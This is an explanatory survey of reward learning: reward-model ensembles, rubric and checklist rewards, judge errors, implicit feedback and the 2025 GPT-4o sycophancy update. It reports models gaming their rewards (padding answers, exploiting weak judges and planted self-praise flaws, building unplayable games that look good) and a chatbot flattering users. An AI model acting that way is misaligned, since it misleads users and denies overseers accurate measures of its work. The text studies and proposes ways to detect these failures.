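In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious methods did not over-optimise even when choosing from 12,500 responses. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

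Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning. This is what one would expect if ensembles mainly remove errors particular to individual models. When one model scores a response too high, the other scores can reveal the mistake, but not if all the models fail to account for the same quality.

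### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can also keep collecting comparisons as the model changes, as Christiano and colleagues did for the backflip. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why this can help even if the reward is never complete. In the recommendation example, the reward should start with revenue and engagement because both are low and easy to increase. Once the attributes are balanced, no exchange between them improves the total, so people should stop the system. In their model, regular updates guarantee improvement as long as the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

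Using their reinforcement learning formula, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New rounds reduce only the losses in the β term, so the losses they attribute to lucky errors remain.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, using the gold model to judge new responses to 1,000 prompts in each. The best approach was to train each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the language model from its original version. By the last round, gold scores stayed positive at KL divergences where they had become negative in the first. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

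Restarting mattered because the effects of over-optimisation were hard to undo. When the researchers instead kept training the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

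## Do written rubrics close the gap?

Fresh comparisons and restarts limit the damage from a reward model's errors, but engineers still can't read what the model rewards. A rubric puts the criteria in writing, so people can inspect and edit them. Engineers can also use a different rubric for every prompt. That would help the ferry company, whose single formula could not work for both the cyclist and the passenger with a car, a dog and a wheelchair.

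### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate rubric for each prompt. The judge, a second language model, marks every criterion as met or not met. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge thinks the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. The researchers give a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones. With those weights, an invented rubric for the question about bicycles could be:

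- says that bicycles are allowed (1.0);
- gives the fare (0.7);
- says when cyclists board (0.3).

An answer that leaves out the fare gets 1.3 out of 2.0 points, a reward of 0.65. The crisp and padded answers both get the full reward of 1 because they contain the same three facts. Separating them requires a fourth criterion, such as "leaves out what the passenger doesn't need", which Gunjal and colleagues would call a pitfall. With a weight of 0.9, this criterion lowers the padded answer's reward to 2.0/2.9, or 0.69, while the crisp answer still gets 1.

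A constitution is a related kind of explicit reward, a list of general principles that a judge applies to every prompt. Bai and colleagues introduced training on one in 2022 as Constitutional AI. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using one fixed list of general criteria for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", it did worse than with rubrics for each prompt, because the list left out what particular questions required.

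### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on about 20,000 medical prompts and the other on about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics, usually working from a reference answer. Compared with training on a judge's plain mark out of 10, training on rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

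The best results came from having the judge read the rubric and then give the response a single overall mark, rather than from the weighted sum. In a separate test, removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance did not worsen the results. The criteria seem to have helped mainly by showing the judge what to look for.

Another of their experiments, on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, suggests where the benefit comes from:

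| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. Much of the gain may come from giving the judge more information about a good answer, whether or not it is in a rubric. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, written by physicians, so it favors a model trained on rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to attribute to similarity between the training and the test.

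Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. To write a checklist, they collected responses of varying quality to an instruction and asked a language model to list the ways a response could fail. A judge then scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, 25 times, and they averaged the scores. For items that a program can check exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, they also included the program's result in the average. They trained on pairs of responses that differed clearly on at least one item.

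| Test | Before training | Trained with a leading reward model | Trained with checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method tested that improved every score. But the first three tests, like checklists, measure whether a response obeys stated constraints. The last two compare whole responses to ordinary requests, and the reward model did better on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. These results therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

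Rubrics can also supplement rewards that check correctness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that penalises bad reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### When the judge is wrong

A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes.

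To study the judge's errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on medical and science prompts, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started crediting and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

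| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, most of the chatbot's apparent improvement came from credit that the panel would not have given. Chatbots with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern. On HealthBench, the chatbot trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

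Both judges made the same few kinds of error, in similar proportions. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the response never made, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the specific claim. For example, a judge grading an answer about a ferry might mark "gives the fare for bicycles" as met when the answer says only that fares are reasonable.

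Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76. The weak judge was only slightly worse than the others at marking ordinary responses, but far worse on responses that training had fitted to its mistakes. The panel agreed with the experts no more than the strong judge did, so some of the disagreements in the table's second row may be the panel's errors.

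### When the rubric leaves something out

To study the second kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical chatbot trained with the strong judge to those from the original chatbot. The panel preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

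| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A reward written separately for each question also led to padded answers.

The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding the presence of something. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a specific fact, a safety warning or clear formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance in weight is understandable because an author can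 list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer could mislead or ramble.

Language models rather than people made all the overall judgements here. The judges without rubrics also had instructions that defined the qualities in the table and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The experiment therefore compares a detailed rubric with a short general one that penalises exactly what the trained chatbot did. Patients might value completeness more than these judges did, but they probably wouldn't welcome the extra errors.

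The evidence for the causal explanation is also only correlational so far. For a given prompt, responses that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false didn't rise with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01), which suggests that the chatbot made more errors mainly because it said more. Mahmoud and colleagues list a test of the explanation as a next step, which would mean shifting weight towards avoiding errors and training again. They also trained each version only once.

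They do report a milder decline on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. They link this to its more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. But the chatbot had not trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave this rating did not see them, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the prompts.

Viswanathan and colleagues had met a similar problem early on, when their model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. They added one requirement, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. The response had to address the request directly, in a fitting style and without excessive or off-topic information. In effect, they had to add a general judgement of quality to the specific criteria.

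### Comparisons with human ratings

A few studies compare rubric scores with people's ratings. *CogEvol* (2026), a company's report on models that generate slides and interactive web pages for lessons, comes closest to testing the whole reward. Its judges score each page on written scales for qualities like layout, teaching value and scientific correctness. A person rated 128 pages from 0 to 5 for overall quality without seeing the scores.

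| Version of the reward | Rank correlation with the human ratings |
|---|---|
| Judges with the original instructions | 0.672 |
| Judges with a clearer description of each mark | 0.741 |
| The same judges plus automatic tests of the page | 0.749 |

These correlations are fairly strong, but they probably overstate how closely the reward matches people's judgments. The team used the same measure to choose among versions of the judges' instructions, and the ratings appear to come from one person. The pages also ranged from a small model's weak attempts to a large model's good ones, which are easy to tell apart, but in training the reward has to rank several attempts by the same model at the same task.

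The largest disagreement was deliberate and concerned pages that looked finished but did nothing when a user clicked. The reward gave 18 such pages zero, while the human rater gave 13 of them a little credit for their appearance. The team kept the zeros because a model trained on an earlier reward, which scored games mostly from screenshots, had learned to produce attractive games that nobody could play. Under the new tests, that model scored 18.8 out of 100 on games, while a model trained with the tests in its reward scored 57.6. A reward that matched this person's ratings more closely might therefore have been worse to train on.

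*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a model's scores for tutoring responses with those of eight people who had taught mathematics. The rank correlation for overall quality was 0.707. But the model and the teachers used the same three criteria (usefulness, caring and sounding human), so the correlation is evidence that the model can apply those criteria. It would be the same if the criteria left out something important, such as whether the student learned anything.

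A rubric's omissions and odd weights matter even when people do the marking. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the marks that three Korean language and literature majors gave to 6 student essays and 24 essays by language models, using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more, and spelling and appropriate register accounted for 44.7% of that lead. Every rating of a model's essay reached the maximum for spelling, so that criterion did not separate the models' essays from each other. A reader who gave more weight to ideas might agree with every mark and still rank the essays quite differently.

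### Rewriting the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every habit a model picks up in training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore add criteria during training. A language model compares the responses in eight pairs and turns the differences between the better and worse ones into new criteria. If responses start opening with a paragraph of praise for the question, a criterion against such praise can appear in the next round.

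The method beat both fixed human-written rubrics and a judge's plain overall score. The test also relied on rubrics, but these contained none of the new criteria, which rules out the simplest way of inflating the result. The method still depends on a language model to find faults, so any fault that the model misses or rates favorably will stay out of the rubric.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the text alone and change which criteria count. At each training step, they randomly remove some of the criteria before calculating the reward:

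$$\tilde r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

where m_j is 1 if criterion j stays in and 0 if it drops out. All responses to a prompt face the same selection, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as a tidy bulleted summary for "well-organized", now pays off only some of the time. A response that is better in many ways scores well under almost any selection.

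Near-duplicate criteria make random dropping less effective. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains seven times in eight. The researchers also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved results further.

To measure quality, they had a stronger judge score responses on tests outside the training data. These are the results for their largest model, with about half the criteria removed:

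| Test | Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Random half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | All criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | Random half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ending the ordinary training on ResearchQA at its best point would have given 67.5, well above the 57.4 that remained with dropout. Dropout is useful mainly when engineers don't know where that point is. It also can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author never wrote.

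### Testing rubrics before use

Another approach is to attack a rubric before any model trains on it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with tasks that require a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, using documents that report no prevention trials. A language model wrote a rubric for this task that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. Another model then wrote an answer designed to score well, which asserted 0.0% and received 100 points out of 100. An honest answer, which explained that the probability can't be estimated from the documents, received 36.

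Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics from each of 11 models were exploited. On a harder set of 45 tasks, rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allows were never exploited, so the tasks can be graded safely.

The percentages are not very reliable. With the same attacks and scores, changing only the setup that decided whether an answer was dishonest raised the exploitation rate for one model's 45 rubrics from 33.3% to 75.6% or 66.7%. The ranking of rubric writers also holds only for these artificial tasks, where the right response is to decline.

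Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, build such testing into how they write rewards for AI agents that do office work. They try each draft on examples that should pass, examples with a planted error, and near misses. They accept a correction only if it fixes a failure and breaks nothing that already worked. They then freeze the reward while the agent uses it to revise its work because, they argue, changing the reward could raise the score even if the work hadn't improved. Unlike adding criteria during training, this means they can't respond to new tricks until the next round.

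On two benchmarks, the frozen rewards ranked pairs of results without contradicting the benchmark's own grader in 82.3% and 80.5% of cases. Both the graders and the judges that labelled the test examples were mostly programs and models. The researchers did not use the rewards for reinforcement learning, where optimization would be more likely to exploit any remaining errors.

Better examples can also help a language model write rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) gives the model rubrics from similar questions before it writes a new one. The resulting scores were closer to those from human-written rubrics than the scores from the other methods tested.

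### Noticing exploitation

Engineers could also try to detect when a model starts to exploit its judge. This is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows which flaws the judge has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created known flaws by adding a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise.

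In six of eight experiments, the model found and exploited the planted flaw. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it took 116 steps to find a preference for certain words and 478 to find one for self-praise. The researchers link the timing to how often good responses happened to have the feature early in training. When many did, training reinforced the feature along with what made the responses good. The self-praising model trained on medical prompts scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the flaw.

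Researchers can use known starting points like these to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built one such detector, an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. Planted flaws are probably simpler than real ones, which overlap and may resemble good writing.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no second judge. They have the chatbot write responses with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the chatbot learns the rubrics' criteria during training. With the weak judges, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judges' own scores kept rising. Engineers can use this signal to decide when to stop training, but they can't use it to detect wrong criteria, because it measures progress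 towards meeting whatever criteria the rubric contains.

### Recovering principles from comparisons

Instead of writing criteria first, researchers can collect people's choices and look for principles that would explain them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as a search for a short constitution:

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{|c| \le n}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)$$

Here p_o is people's original choices, p_M(c) is the choices language model M makes when following constitution c, and n is the maximum number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which p_o and p_M(c) match.

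A language model proposes principles that could explain people's choices. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests those on the comparisons, and discards any that don't help. For example, if a model using the principles "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the answer that names a source" matched people's choices on 68 of 100 comparisons, agreement would be 68%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

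A principle can predict choices without being the reason for them, just as a reward model can learn to reward length instead of correctness. But an engineer who reads the principle can decide not to reward it, so the method is also useful for checking the data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) likewise learns readable descriptions of preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) does the same for what a preference model has inferred, and aims to let people edit it.

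Principles need weights, which comparisons can also supply. Suppose a rater scores answers for accuracy and clarity, with weights a and 1 − a. If the rater prefers an answer that is 2 points better on accuracy and 1 point worse on clarity, then 2a must exceed 1 − a, so a is above 1/3. If the same rater also prefers an answer that is 1 point worse on accuracy and 1 point better on clarity, a is below 1/2. If a third choice requires a to be above 2/3, no weights fit all three choices, so either the rater made a mistake or a weighted sum of these criteria doesn't describe their judgement.

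*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied this reasoning to 80 people who had compared chatbot responses, using up to eight choices from each. The method can narrow the range of a person's possible weights and expose contradictions. The paper recommends testing the weights separately on new comparisons, because weights that fit a few past choices may predict later ones poorly.

Spangher and colleagues compared written criteria with a model trained on the same human choices, and found that the criteria captured most of the predictable preference, but less of it in creative writing than in code. This comparison is a better guide than raw agreement, which is hard to interpret because people also disagree with one another. Viswanathan and colleagues made a looser comparison on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward picks the better of two responses. Their checklists, which came from the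 instructions and not from people's choices, were right 88.5% of the time on reasoning and 71.4% on safety, compared with 98.1% and 93.0% for the leading reward model. Yet that reward model made their chatbot worse at following instructions on two of the three tests where checklists made it better.

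## What else can people's behaviour tell a reward learner?

Comparisons and rubrics require people to make deliberate judgements, but people also show what they want when they demonstrate a task, grab a robot's arm, rewrite a chatbot's draft or complain about an answer. A program that learns a reward function can use this behaviour as evidence if it has a rule for interpreting it.

### Treating behaviour as a choice

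Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one rule for many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and link each option to something the robot could do. They then assume that the person picks option c* with probability

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

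Here C is the set of options, ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, and r is the reward for that whole trajectory. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When the person chooses between two clips and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. After seeing the choice, the learner increases its belief in the reward functions under which that choice was likely.

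In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, although nobody lists them. Suppose a person shows a robot how to cross a room with a rug, and takes the second of these three routes. The learner compares two candidate reward functions (the numbers are invented). Both subtract 1 point per step, and one also subtracts 5 points for walking on the rug.

| Route | Steps | Reward if the rug doesn't matter | Reward if it does |
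|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 4 | −4 | −9 |
| Around the rug | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| A longer detour | 8 | −8 | −8 |

With a β of 1, the person would go around the rug 12% of the time if the rug didn't matter and 84% of the time if it did. After seeing the person go around it once, a learner that started at a 50% probability that the rug matters would move to 88%. With a β of 0.1, which describes a very careless person, the same demonstration would raise the probability only to 54%. The learner has to assume some value of β, because it can't separate what people value from the mistakes they make using behaviour alone.

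A correction takes more interpretation, because the learner has to turn a push into a trajectory. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup 10 cm above a table, and a person pushes it up by 4 cm halfway along. The options are all the pushes the person could have made, including none. For each one, the learner bends the original path smoothly through the new point and keeps both ends fixed. With the 4 cm push, the cup's height at five evenly spaced moments would be 10, 12, 14, 12 and 10 cm. The learner scores this path against the paths that other pushes would have produced, so it also learns from the person not pushing the arm up by 8 cm. It learns nothing about where the cup should end up, because all the paths end in the same place.

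Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to several other kinds of behaviour:

- Someone who switches a robot off prefers it to stay where it is rather than carry on.
- Someone who punishes a robot probably expected it to do better, so the learner should compare what it did with what they expected.
- Someone who says "do not go into the water" probably doesn't want the robot to stand still, or they would have said so.
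- People who leave a carpet spotless have probably been avoiding it.

A learner can combine these clues by multiplying their probabilities. In the researchers' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

The framework is flexible because r can score a trajectory as a whole. Its main weakness is that the learner has to guess which options the person had. If the person in the example went around the rug because a chair blocked the direct route, a learner that assumed this route was open would draw the wrong conclusion. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

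### A written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also a choice, since the designer could have written a different one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that a robot should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

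where V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered.

Suppose her reward subtracts 1 point per square of dirt and happens to give lava 0. None of her test maps had lava, so the robot would have behaved in the same way on them whatever value she gave it. The written 0 is therefore no evidence about lava. (The value for grass is different, because changing it could have changed the robot's route.) Suppose the robot considers three possible values for lava equally likely, and has a choice of two routes:

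| True value of a lava square | Short route: 2 dirt, 2 lava | Long route: 6 dirt |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 8 | −6 |
| 0, as written | −2 | −6 |
| −10 | −22 | −6 |

A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava, because that short route scores −2 and the long one scores −6. A robot that is uncertain about the reward still takes the short route if it goes by the average, which is also better for that route, at −5.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one.

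In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no category for lava and received only raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. They generated the faulty rewards themselves rather than collecting them from human designers, whose mistakes may follow patterns that the formula doesn't capture.

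The ferry company could use the same idea. If it had tested its penalty per sentence only on simple questions, the penalty would be good evidence of what the company wants for those questions, but poor evidence of what it wants for the passenger with a car, a dog and a wheelchair. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask before shortening its answer to that passenger.

### Laughter, mood and facial expressions

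People give some signals without effort because they don't intend them as feedback. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for such signals in 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots. They turned each signal into a reward and trained a separate chatbot on it, with a KL penalty. To measure laughter, for example, they counted each "ha" in the user's reply. Mechanical Turk workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five qualities, for a total of up to 35 points.

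| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Positive mood in the user's replies | 15.40 |
| Questions asked by the chatbot | 14.71 |
| Number of words the user typed | 13.70 |
| Length of the conversation | 13.57 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 13.00 |
| Laughter | 12.98 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that mood is a better source of rewards than votes, which users rarely cast. But the margins of error are about 1.5 points either way, so the ranking is uncertain. More importantly, their trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the model they had started from, but no better quality ratings. The researchers think their rewards cover only part of what makes a conversation good.

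A chatbot trained on a mixture of these rewards without a KL penalty asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the maximum length, mostly with nonsense.

Faces are harder to read than text, since a smile can express frustration as well as pleasure. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it.

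The researchers trained a network to predict the taxi's rewards from the viewers' expressions and head movements. It ranked the three events better than chance on recordings held back from training. In live tests with 10 new viewers, the taxi adjusted its driving to their reactions and scored better than random driving in 9 of the 10 sessions. The network also transferred to a robot that sorted rubbish. When the researchers averaged the network's predictions across viewers, its ranking of eight runs had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking.

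Random driving is easy to beat, and the viewers had nothing else to look at. The payments also determined in advance what the viewers wanted, so the study is evidence that faces can reveal whether someone is winning or losing money, which is much simpler than what they think of a poem. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use the technique without consent, for example to make political messages more persuasive.

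### Replies to chatbots

Chatbot users often give feedback in words, such as "I asked for a table". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such replies in two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

This feedback is hard to extract. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But when GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

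Rewarding whatever earns praise would create a different problem by encouraging chatbots to answer requests they should refuse. Some users congratulate a chatbot for such answers, so the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

The researchers then asked whether complaints can improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and they trained two smaller models on the results. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

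| Model and test | Rewritten without the complaint | Rewritten with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has long and detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

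Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the language models used as judges instead. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. With feedback, the share of revisions that fixed the problem rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. For cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, they asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

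These figures are less reliable than they look because another language model determined what counted as fixed, and its agreement with a human check was weak on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was strong (0.81) on a second set of answers, in which the researchers had planted the errors. On that set, the judge chose the larger model's fixed answer 55% of the time and the smaller model's 81% of the time. So judges overlook real corrections, especially of errors that capable models also miss, but the 34% may exaggerate how often.

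Some feedback is also personal. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference that other users may not share. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest could still help a chatbot adapt to one person. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines users' replies with their earlier conversations for this purpose, and reports clear gains in personalisation.

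### Learning from a reply without a reward model

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the labelling and the rewriting. They show a model the user's next message and measure how it changes the probability of each word in the original answer. The score of word i is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

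where x is the conversation so far, y is the answer, o is the user's next message, and π is the probability that the model gives to a word. Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose that including this reply in the model's context raises the probability of "YES" from 0.60 to 0.66 and lowers that of "water" from 0.50 to 0.05 (invented numbers). Their scores are 0.1 and −2.3, so training keeps the "YES" and discourages what follows. One complaint about the whole answer thus gives every word its own score. Under idealised assumptions, the researchers show that these scores add up to the user's hidden reward for the answer, apart from a normalising term.

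They trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations and gave each model five tests. Most scores rose a little. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. The only score to fall by more than 0.1 points was Qwen3-4B's on hard mathematics and coding prompts, which went from 9.0 to 7.8. Language models act as judges in three of the five tests, so some of the gains may reflect the judges' preferences rather than users'.

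The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model in a similar way on critiques that followed its reasoning step by step. This model scored 16.11 points higher than one trained on a plain right-or-wrong reward. The critic was another model, so we don't yet know whether users' much vaguer complaints could help as much.

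Users also edit what a chatbot writes. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, an edit is a comparison in which the person prefers the new version to the old one. Unlike an ordinary comparison, an edit also shows which words the person wanted to change.

### Thumbs-up and the flattering chatbot

User ratings can be misleading evidence of what users want when developers optimise for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

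In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

For example, suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering one gets 0.8 and a thumbs-up from 90%. If the total is the main reward plus w times the share of thumbs-up, the flattering answer gets the higher total once w exceeds about 0.67, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest one.

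OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

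### Saying what should change

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) instead show a person one clip and ask what should change. The person might type "move farther from the stove".

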